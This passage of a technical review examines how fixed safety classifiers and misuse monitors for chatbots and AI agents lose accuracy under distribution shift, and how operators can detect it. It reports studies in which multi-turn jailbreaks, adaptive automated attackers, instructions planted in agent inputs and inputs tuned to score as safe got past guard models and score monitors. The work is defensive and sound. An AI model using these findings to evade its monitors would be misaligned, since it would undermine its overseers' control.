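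The recall figures give a steadier comparison. They appear to average the share of abusive comments caught and the share of acceptable comments passed, because the F1 scores would otherwise be impossible. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The older classifier fell from 66.1% to 60.5%, and the other from 69.3% to 66.6%. The gap between them almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.1 points, but this effect is much smaller than the fall in F1 suggests.

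In a second test, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 31 points on later comments but by little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news coverage adds new words while keeping the old ones, so a classifier trained on recent comments can also handle older subjects.

They also describe a 2020 study in which Florio and coauthors trained two classifiers on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. Between September 2018 and February 2019, F1 fell by 22.7 points for a BERT model (an early type of language model) and by 28.4 points for a simpler classifier.

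*HALTT* (2026) reports that such research consistently finds sharp drops in performance on comments written long before or after the training data. The small loss in Civil Comments is an exception. According to *Hatevolution* (2025), earlier work on adapting hate speech classifiers to language change covered only BERT-style and non-neural models. Those results may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly newer safety classifiers degrade.

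### How long fixed classifiers lasted

Sangfor's commercial classifier needed retraining soonest. It went into service on 30 March 2026, and Ming and colleagues report that 15 new threats required additional training between April and June. The original version was tested on examples drawn largely from its own mistakes. It caught only 42.6% of harmful requests on the gambling test. On the role-play test, it caught 97.4% but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless requests.

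The last column of the table applies the example operator's limits to each case.

| Inputs | Period tested | Result with fixed weights | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, 2023 | Nine months | Recall fell from 99.8% to 94.5% | Yes, throughout |
| News-site comments, 2017 | One later year | Recall probably fell from about 87% to 84.5% | No, because of false positives |
| German newspaper comments | Eight months | Average recall over both classes fell from 66.1% to 60.5% | No, from the first month |
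| Italian tweets | Six months | F1 fell by 22.7 or 28.4 points | Unknown |
| Sangfor's traffic, 2026 | About two months | 15 threats required new training | Unknown overall |

An operator can't assume that any of these periods will hold for another deployment. How long a classifier lasts depends on how far its error rates start from the operator's limits, which varies greatly between these studies. It also depends on the model and its training data. When Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a model about a third the size on the same month of jailbreaks, its recall over the following months was 93.5% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% for the larger model.

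The errors come from changes in the inputs, not from the passage of time itself. The German classifier's F1 fell more between February and March 2020 than in the previous three months combined. The inputs to a service whose users quickly share new jailbreaks may likewise change more in a week than a homework helper's inputs do in a year.

An operator can get a better estimate by labeling samples of its own traffic from several past months and measuring the classifier's recall and false positive rate on each. The samples should all come from after the classifier's training data ended, because earlier ones make it look more durable than it is. In the German study, overall F1 was 63.2% for the classifier whose training data overlapped with the test period and 59.0% for the one trained only on earlier comments. Even with later samples, the estimate holds only if drift continues at a similar pace.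 German comments from 2019 would not have shown how much the vocabulary would change in March 2020.

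## What if inputs depend on earlier ones?

The meaning of a message often depends on the messages before it, and what a user sends next can depend on the classifier's last verdict. Standard tests don't measure the effect of either dependence because they score each text as an independent draw from a stable distribution. A classifier can therefore pass such a test and still fail on whole conversations or as soon as users react to its verdicts.

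Dependence also makes a test sample less informative. Messages from one conversation share a writer and a subject, so the classifier tends to get many of them right or wrong together. The standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, then 1,000 messages from 50 conversations are about as informative as 208 independent ones.

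### How errors accumulate

As with a long document split into pieces, false alarms accumulate if a system stops a conversation as soon as its classifier flags any message. With a false positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, the system stops 1 − 0.99ⁿ of harmless conversations with n messages:

| Messages in the conversation | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
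| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations are about chemistry, and the classifier flags 20% of the messages in them and no other harmless messages. The false positive rate per message is still 1%, but the system stops only 4.9% of harmless 20-message conversations. That includes nearly all the chemistry conversations, so the service would be almost unusable for chemistry students without other users noticing a problem.

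Recall also rises if harm is visible in several messages. A classifier that catches half of openly harmful messages has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of five. But if every message in a harmful conversation looks harmless by itself, the classifier flags each one about as often as any harmless message. With independent errors, a harmful 20-message conversation has the same 18% chance of being stopped as a harmless one, and changing the threshold for single messages cannot separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

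### Scoring messages and scoring sessions

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls harm "direct" if a single message expresses a harmful intent, and "contextual" if several messages express it only in combination. With session-level scoring, the classifier reads the whole conversation, so it at least has the information it needs to recognise contextual harm. The paper also warns against counting a flag on any one message as a success, because the agent might have refused that message anyway.

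The labels have to cover the whole session too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) assigns each conversation one label for harmful intent and another for harmful content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A company might log such requests to find repeat abusers, while the operator of a consumer chatbot might only want to block harmful content.

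Existing classifiers perform poorly on jailbreaks spread over several messages. In tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard, used as an input filter, let through 3% of single-message jailbreaks collected from users but 76% of a fixed set of 600 multi-message attempts. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before classifying, let through 1% and 74%.

Wang and colleagues also tested three session-level classifiers that read the replies. On the fixed set, 22.7% of attempts produced a harmful answer with no classifier, compared with 22.3% with Llama Guard, 14.8% with WildGuard and 10.7% with GuardReasoner. In a second test, an automated attacker that adapted its messages to the replies succeeded in 91% of 100 attempts with no classifier and in 95% or 96% with one, depending on the classifier. That difference is within the margin of error, so the classifiers had no measurable benefit in this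 test. All three date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*PsychoPass* (2026) compares Llama Guard 4 with a simple classifier that uses statistics on the course of the whole conversation. On six-turn conversations, the simple classifier had a recall of 72%, compared with 24% for Llama Guard 4. But its precision was 32%, compared with 43%, which implies that it raised nearly five times as many false alarms. Part of its higher recall therefore comes from flagging more conversations, but it also ranked them better, with an AUROC of 70% compared with 58%. Without the last turn, recall fell to 64% for the simple classifier and 16% for Llama Guard 4, which matters because a verdict that depends on the final message may come too late.

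A classifier can also score well on a session-level test just because the harmful and harmless sessions differ in length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes 1,800 sessions from the CoSafe dataset in which every harmful session had three turns and every harmless one had a single turn. Counting turns gave an AUROC of 100%, and the paper's own session score came close to that. When the comparison included only three-turn sessions, the session score's AUROC fell to 8%, far worse than chance. Another version of the score still reached 99%, so the failure doesn't rule out session-level scoring, but an operator should check that the harmful and harmless test sessions have similar lengths.

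The guarded model may also become less safe as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested assistants in conversations up to 101 messages long, in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal. The assistants' share of safe replies declined. If this happens in deployment, an input the classifier misses late in a conversation is more likely to lead to a harmful answer than one it misses at the start.

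### Tool-using agents

An AI agent works in a series of steps, such as reading a file, running a command and sending a message. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) names two benchmarks, TraceSafe and ATBench, that score complete runs and include risks that emerge only across steps. When *AgentDoG* (2026) tests existing safety classifiers, it instead splits each run into exchanges between user and agent, and counts the whole run as unsafe if the classifier flags any of them. False positives therefore accumulate over a run, as they do in conversations.

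*EMBGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical environments, treats each step as an independent test case. This measures how well a classifier judges individual steps, but not how many harmless runs it would interrupt.

*ToolSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge single steps in three agent datasets. In one of the paper's scoring modes, GPT-4o's recall was 63%, 44% and 99%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 14%, 7% and 21% of harmless steps. If errors were independent across steps, even the 7% rate would interrupt about half of all harmless ten-step runs.

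*StepGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for three safety classifiers on whole runs and on single steps. The whole-run scores are averages over three datasets.

| Classifier | Whole runs | Steps, TS-Bench-Harm | Steps, TS-Bench-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 19.1% | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 15.7% | 82.3% | 26.1% |
| ProGuard-7B | 33.1% | 82.4% | 9.6% |

The datasets differ and F1 depends on the share of harmful items, so these results don't show that whole runs are harder to judge than steps. F1 differs more between the two step-level datasets than between the averages for runs and steps. This is probably partly because TS-Bench-Dojo draws on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read. An ordinary step such as sending an email can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it. A classifier may therefore need the history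 of a run even to judge a single step.

Harmful work can also span several conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that uses information from earlier conversations, so that several moderately suspicious signals can together trigger a review. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 85.0% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor had to wrongly flag 9.01% to catch the same share of campaigns. When the ratio was ten to one, the monitor with memory caught 81–87% of campaigns at false positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, while the standard one caught 75% at 2.7%. An operator can add such a monitor without changing the classifier's weights, but it has to store information about users' past conversations.

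### Five components that can change

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its inputs naturally depend on its earlier decisions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify the changes that such a program can meet. Each step involves the state of the environment s, an observation o, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward r:

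p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift is a change in at least one of these five factors. The first, p(s), is a separate factor only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from earlier steps.

The following mapping extends Wibowo and colleagues' scheme to chat systems, which they do not discuss. The classifier takes the place of the learning program, its action is to allow or block, and the state includes the conversation so far and the user's purpose.

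| Component | Counterpart in a filtered chat system | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s₀) | Who starts a conversation, and why | The service opens in a new country |
| Observation, p(o given s) | What the classifier receives | The software begins to cut off older messages |
| Policy implementation, p(a given s, o) | How fixed weights produce a verdict | The operator changes the threshold |
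| Transitions, p(s′ given s, a) | How the user and the guarded model respond to a verdict | More users rephrase after a refusal |
| Reward, p(r given s, a, s′) | Which verdicts count as correct | The operator bans a subject it used to allow |

Covariate and label shift in opening messages are changes in the initial state, and concept shift is a change in the reward. None of the three standard types covers changes in transitions, because they do not describe how one input leads to the next.

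The scheme also defines three regimes by when the change happens. The change happens between training and deployment in the out-of-distribution regime, and during ongoing interaction in the non-stationary regime. The combined regime includes both, as when an operator launches in a new country and users there later change how they respond to refusals.

Data can change without a shift in this sense. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles always move one cell per step, so what the program observes keeps changing, but a shift occurs only when the movement rule changes. Similarly, if the same share of users has always rephrased after a refusal, their rephrased messages are not a new shift. A classifier trained only on opening messages may still do badly on them.

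Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate loss after a shift separately from the recovery that follows. In one experiment, a learning program called DQN succeeded about 96% of the time in a grid world until the obstacles began to move. Its success rate fell as low as 66%, then recovered to 91% by the end because the program kept learning. The immediate loss is the most important measure for a fixed classifier, which can't recover this way. If a shift cuts its recall from 90% to 60%, recall stays near 60% until the inputs change again or the operator adjusts the threshold, the policy text or the surrounding monitors.

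An operator should measure the immediate loss on new examples alone. In the grid-world experiments, this loss was never more than 2 percentage points, even when performance later fell by half. The success rate was an average over the last 50 episodes, so one new episode could change it by at most 2 points. A rolling average of a classifier's recall would understate a sudden loss in the same way.

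Tolerance of a change in one component is also weak evidence of tolerance of changes in the others. Wibowo and colleagues cite a test of a trained program that controlled a simulated running robot without further learning. Random noise in its observations cut its reward by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions cut it by 34%.

### Users who react to the classifier

Determined users find gaps in fixed classifiers. Three lines of research model how people adapt to a classifier, with different assumptions about who adapts and how the developer can respond.

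In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and coauthors treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for changing a message and rewarded if it gets through the filter. They calculated the spammer's best response to a standard filter, then built a filter that anticipated it. Against such a spammer, the new filter made far fewer serious errors than the standard one. The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and methods, which is rarely true in practice.

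*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and coauthors, studies people who want a favourable decision, such as loan applicants. The developer first chooses a classifier. A person with features x then presents features x′ if the benefit exceeds the cost c(x, x′), but the correct label still depends on x. The developer should therefore choose the classifier that works best after people have reacted. If the classifier produces a single score and everyone can change theirs by a limited amount, the developer may only need to move the threshold.

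Suppose an input filter receives 10,000 harmful and 990,000 harmless requests a day. The operator can set the threshold at 0.5 or 0.4 and considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. People who send harmful requests can lower a request's score by up to 0.1 without making the answer less useful to them, but they do so only if this gets the request past the filter. People who send harmless requests don't adjust them, and 1% of these requests score above 0.5 and 3% above 0.4. The first four rows of the table show how many harmful requests fall in each score range.

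| | Before any reaction | After users react to 0.5 | After users react to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Above 0.6 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| **Cost of errors with threshold 0.5** | 29,900 | 69,900 | 29,900 |
| **Cost of errors with threshold 0.4** | 39,700 | 39,700 | 49,700 |

Before anyone reacts to it, a threshold of 0.5 gives a recall of 90% and the lower cost. Then 2,000 requests move just below 0.5, and recall falls to 70%. On the new data, a threshold of 0.4 seems to give a recall of 95%, but once the operator lowers the threshold, 500 other requests move below 0.4 and recall is only 90%. The requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.6 return to their old scores, because lowering their scores by 0.1 no longer puts them below the threshold. The threshold of 0.5 then appears to have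 the lower cost again, so an operator who always chose the threshold with the lower cost on current data would switch back and forth forever.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and coauthors, gives a general account of such cases. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. In the example, θ is only the threshold. A setting θ is "performatively stable" if no other setting has a lower loss on D(θ). It is "performatively optimal" if no other setting has a lower loss once people have reacted to whichever setting is deployed. Neither threshold in the example is stable, but 0.4 is optimal because its loss after users react is 49,700, compared with 69,900 for 0.5.

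Perdomo and coauthors prove that repeatedly choosing the best settings for the current data leads to a stable point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the distribution moves when the settings change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes. In the example, a small change in the threshold can move thousands of requests at once, so the theorem does not apply.

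The operator should therefore compare thresholds by their results after users have had time to react. In the example, this comparison would still not find an acceptable threshold if the filter needed a recall of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. Recall is too low at a threshold of 0.5, and the false positive rate is 3% at a threshold of 0.4.

Harmless users also react to refusals. Some learn to avoid the words that trigger them, which lowers the false positive rate. Others leave, which raises the share of harmful requests among the remaining traffic.

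### Is there a ceiling over unlimited decisions?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that classifiers face a mathematical limit when they make an unlimited number of decisions. The paper concerns AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to their own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. In the terms used for a request filter, δₙ is the miss rate and TPRₙ is one minus the false positive rate. Scrivens requires two things of the gate:

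- Σδₙ is finite, so the total risk stays limited.
- ΣTPRₙ is infinite, so the system never stops improving.

The main theorem states that a classifier cannot meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap and δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p > 1. Overlap implies that TPRₙ ≤ Cδₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A stricter classifier must therefore also reject more safe changes, and the proof shows that ΣTPRₙ stays finite. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover some slower schedules, such as δₙ = 1/(n ln² n).

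A second result covers a limited number of decisions, N. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes have normal distributions whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, and the δₙ add up to at most B, the expected number of safe changes accepted is at most:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the count assumes that every proposed change is safe. With Δ = 1 and B = 1, the limit is about 9 out of 100 changes but only 87 out of a million.

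No theorem is needed to show that a gate with a fixed threshold and stable inputs fails the first requirement, because any constant miss rate above zero adds up without limit. This weakens the experimental evidence. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural controller, and all of them failed. In a separate test on synthetic data with Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure because the miss rate is constant, but a classifier with a constant miss rate of one in a billion would also fail.

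Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts only changes small enough for a mathematical proof to guarantee safety. In one experiment, it accepted all 500 proposed changes without error, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers on the same controller. At the size used for the classifiers, a typical change would have been over 20 times larger than the verifier allowed. A request filter has no clear equivalent, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless request.

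The ceiling applies to a request filter only if several assumptions hold. One is that the operator requires the total number of misses to stay finite over unlimited time. This requirement makes sense for a system that modifies itself, because one bad change could affect everything that follows. Most chatbot operators instead accept a certain rate of misses, although a limit on the total may be reasonable for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction.

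Harmful requests would also have to overlap with every kind of harmless request. If harmful requests never resembled, say, a third of harmless traffic, the filter could let that third through forever with no risk. Scrivens says the results may not apply when inputs are perfectly separable or when the input space is discrete, as it would be for text. Contextual harm makes overlap more plausible, because a message that looks harmless can be part of a harmful conversation.

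Finally, the distributions would have to stay the same, or at least not become much easier to separate. Scrivens says the limit for N decisions doesn't need this assumption, but the formula uses the same Δ at every step, and users who react to refusals would change Δ.

Even where the ceiling does not strictly apply, the formula shows that a very low miss rate can require blocking most harmless requests. A recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to Δ = 3.6 if scores are normally distributed. If such a filter receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, the operator would have to block about 54% of harmless requests to expect only one miss a day, and about 92% to expect only one a year.

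## Can a deployer detect and identify a shift without labels?

Without labels, a deployer can detect that inputs or scores have changed, but usually cannot tell which type of shift caused the change or whether the classifier now makes more errors. If the inputs stay the same and only their correct labels change, unlabeled data cannot reveal the shift.

### What unlabeled data cannot show

If correct labels change while the input distribution p(x) stays the same, no monitor can detect the change without labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) calls such a shift "unidentifiable". Everything an unlabeled monitor can use, including texts, scores and activations, depends only on the inputs and the fixed weights, so its distribution stays the same too. The monitor is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as it was to raise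 a false one before.

This limit matters little when an operator rewrites its own policy, because the operator already knows the rules have changed, but it matters more when the policy stays the same and the facts behind it change. Suppose chemists discover that a common cleaning product gives off a dangerous gas when heated. Questions about heating it arrive as often as before and get the same low scores, but some of them should now be labeled "harmful".

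If the inputs do change, an operator can learn more from unlabeled data by assuming a particular type of shift. Under label shift, the classifier's scores are enough to detect the change and estimate the new share of harmful text. Under covariate shift, the operator can use labeled training data to find the kinds of text that the classifier often gets wrong, then check whether they have become more common. But *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes both assumptions as unverifiable and often unrealistic.

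Without such an assumption, the same change in scores can have very different causes. Each of the three causes in the table, for instance, would raise the example filter's daily flags from 18,900 to 27,800.

| Cause | Harmful requests | Correct flags | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the change) | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 90% | 1.0% |
| More harmful requests of familiar kinds | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 90% | 1.0% |
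| More harmless chemistry questions | 10,000 | 9,000 | 18,800 | 90% | 1.9% |
| More harmful requests, many in new wording | 30,000 | 18,100 | 9,700 | 60% | 1.0% |

The filter tolerates the increase in familiar requests. The chemistry questions push its false positive rate above the 1.5% limit, and the new wording pushes its recall below the 80% minimum. Full scores would help separate these causes only if the new requests scored differently from the old harmful ones.

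### A sliding-window monitor

Leong tested a monitor based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of numbers. It works as follows:

1. Store the scores of the first w inputs, at a time when traffic is normal. These are the reference scores.
2. Keep the scores of the most recent w inputs, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. For every possible score x, find the share of reference scores that are at most x and the share of recent scores that are at most x. The KS statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares.
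4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

If 98% of the reference scores but only 73% of the recent scores are at most 0.2, D is at least 0.25.

Statistical tables give a threshold for a single comparison, but this monitor makes a new one after every input. With a window of 100, consecutive windows share 99 scores, so their results are highly correlated. Cobb and Van Looveren note that the error rate of a single test generally can't be converted in a simple way into the time until the first false alarm. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. This threshold is imprecise because, with only 50 streams, it depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

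### Small persistent changes

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small deviations instead of comparing windows. A common form keeps a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest score exceeds the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If k is 0.5 and a shift raises the average score by 0.6 standard deviations, the total grows by about 0.1 per input and passes a limit of 10 after about 100 inputs. Low scores reduce the total but never below zero, so a long period of normal traffic cannot mask a later change.

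Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, adapt CUSUM to a change in the harmful share from π to π′. If s is a calibrated probability of harm, each input updates a measure of evidence, R:

Rₜ = max(1, Rₜ₋₁) × [s π′/π + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

When testing for a rise in harmful inputs from 1% to 3% of traffic, an input that is certain to be harmful triples the evidence, and one that is certain to be harmless reduces it by 2%. If the classifier were always certain and correct, R would typically pass 1,000 about 525 requests after the change, or less than a minute of the example filter's traffic. An operator who doesn't know π′ can average over a range of possible values. A higher limit on R makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

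Leong compared ordinary CUSUM with the KS monitor in a simulation where a constant share of inputs came from a shifted distribution. When 4% of inputs were shifted, CUSUM detected at least 80% of shifts, after about 930 inputs. The KS monitor detected that many only when 20% of inputs were shifted, and took about 365 inputs. When 12% were shifted, CUSUM detected every shift after an average of 88 inputs, while the KS monitor detected 55% after an average of 1,421.

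The simulation favours both detectors, because each started at the exact moment of the shift and Leong drew the shifted scores from an artificial distribution. CUSUM's false alarm rate on real traffic is unknown. On harmless prompts from several sources, one run gave a rate near 100% and another gave 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

### Detection delay in 800 runs

Leong's main experiment crossed four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window sizes (100 and 200) and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong fine-tuned on the same safety dataset. The others are Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are about 100 times larger. In each run, the monitor received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were:

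- harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean form of English that mixes in other languages
- harmful prompts inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with text added by an automated attack

Leong counted a detection as valid if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor stayed silent on a paired stream without a shift. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm in every run, but in the other 106 it raised one too early, on the paired stream, or both. The false alarm rate on the paired streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates may be too low, because one of the calibration streams contained the same 500 prompts as the paired streams.

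The mean delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the mean delay for each combination, with both window sizes pooled.

| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Inside long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
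| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Automated attack | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Shifts that are hard to detect with one classifier can be easy to detect with another. The automated attack took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but the least time with Llama Guard 3. Paraphrases were fairly easy to detect with DeBERTa but hard with both larger models. Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa but shows a different pattern. An operator therefore cannot predict the detection delay from the architecture and should test the monitor with their own classifier.

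The overall effect of the pairing of classifier and shift on detection delay is less clear. The pairing explains 18.6% of the variation in delay among the valid runs, but only 2–3% if the excluded runs are counted as very slow detections. Neither figure is reliable, because the excluded runs were false alarms and had no delay to measure.

Some of the shifted texts did not match their shift category. Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so 200 of the 300 long texts lost their harmful passage entirely. The delays for long texts therefore mostly measure how long the monitor took to detect harmless padding. In the samples that Leong checked by hand, 14–20% of the paraphrases and 20–30% of the Singlish texts were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them.

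### Alarms and lost accuracy

The reference prompts in Leong's experiment are all harmless and the shifted prompts are mostly harmful, so the alarm may respond more to the increase in harmful prompts than to the new wording. A classifier that made no errors on the shifted prompts would trigger an early alarm because it would give most of them high scores, while one that scored them as low as harmless prompts would trigger no alarm. Leong did not measure lost accuracy, so a short delay before the alarm does not show that the monitor gives early warning of errors.

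In a smaller test, Leong used 22 harmful inputs that an automated attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 gave most of the same inputs high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. Every run reused the same 22 inputs, which makes these rates imprecise, and four of the inputs lost the added text when the software shortened them. The result is still what one would expect from the method, because missed inputs have normal scores and the monitor uses only scores.

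A monitor can instead compare activations, as the Mahalanobis detector does for single conversations. Leong tried maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two groups of activation vectors. It detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window of shifted inputs, and its false alarm rate on normal windows was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier. It could in principle detect unfamiliar inputs with normal scores, but Leong did not test it on the 22 missed inputs in this experiment. Its alarm does not show whether the unfamiliar inputs are harmful.

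Harmful requests make up 1% of the example filter's traffic, so even a complete change in them could move D by at most 0.01. In one of Leong's tests with a window of 100, the alarm threshold was 0.29. A single KS test at the 5% significance level needs about 37,000 scores in each group for a gap of 0.01 to be significant. The example filter receives that many in under an hour, but ordinary changes in harmless traffic would probably cause larger gaps.

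Leong used DeBERTa to measure the effect of such ordinary variety. When the harmless prompts came from five sources, including programming questions and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing contributed most to the increase. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed these, the scores of the rest differed enough to trigger alarms. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate a monitor on real traffic rather than the classifier's training data.

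Some harmless changes are predictable. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of an animal classifier that receives daytime and night-time photographs. A test against a reference set containing both would raise an alarm every night. They propose giving the monitor the context, here the time of day, so that it doesn't flag differences due to that context. A chatbot operator could similarly compare traffic on school-day evenings, when students ask for homework help, only with traffic from earlier school-day evenings.

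### Conformal prediction

After an alarm, an operator could use conformal prediction to decide which verdicts still to trust. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's score into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The basic version needs n labeled examples that were not used in training:

1. For each example, calculate one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high value means that the classifier did badly.
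2. Sort these values and take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new input, include every label for which one minus its probability is at most the cutoff.
4. Act on the verdict if the set contains exactly one label. Otherwise, send the input to a human reviewer or another fallback.

With a cutoff of 0.6, an input to which the classifier assigns a 70% probability of being harmful gets the set {harmful}, because the value is 0.3 for that label and 0.7 for the other. An input at 55% gets both labels and goes to review.

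Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label. The method guarantees coverage of at least 90%, on average, if the labeled examples and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. Coverage can still be poor on rare classes. If 1% of requests are harmful, overall coverage could be 90% even if the set never contained the correct label for a harmful request.

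A covariate shift breaks exchangeability. The reweighted version corrects for this in the usual way, weighting each old example by p_new(x)/p_old(x) when it calculates the cutoff. The operator can estimate this ratio without new harm labels by training a second, simple classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The safety classifier's parameters stay the same.

Leong applied this repair to the four classifiers, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage before the shift was between 88% and 91.5%. Each pair of figures in the table shows coverage after the shift, first without reweighting and then with it.

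| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% → 81.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% → 56.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% → 76.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, reweighting had almost no effect under any of the three shifts. The second classifier learned from only a few hundred examples, each represented by 768 to 4,096 activations, so it could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old example a ratio close to zero, which Leong's software raised to the permitted minimum of 0.1. This made all the weights equal, but the software reported no error. Leong attributes the small remaining gains at least partly to an artefact of the formula.

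Part of this collapse can occur without any shift. Leong randomly divided normal inputs into two groups and trained a second classifier on Text-Moderation's activations to tell them apart. It reached 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other examples, and about 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. This did not happen with DeBERTa.

Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most, kept the weights from collapsing on public jailbreaks. Coverage rose by 33.0 points to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions for ShieldGemma and at 128 for both models. Leong did not measure whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

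Even these gains may not make a classifier more useful. Leong did not record how often the sets contained both labels, and a system that always included both would have 100% coverage but send every input to review. The test also changed the share of harmful examples from none in the old data to all in the new data, which this kind of reweighting does not correct.

### Tracking errors with a few labels

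An operator with some labels can monitor the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose the following procedure:

1. Measure the error rate on labeled examples from before deployment, and calculate an upper confidence bound, U.
2. As labels for deployment inputs arrive, calculate a lower confidence bound, Lₜ, on the current error rate.
3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the operator can tolerate.

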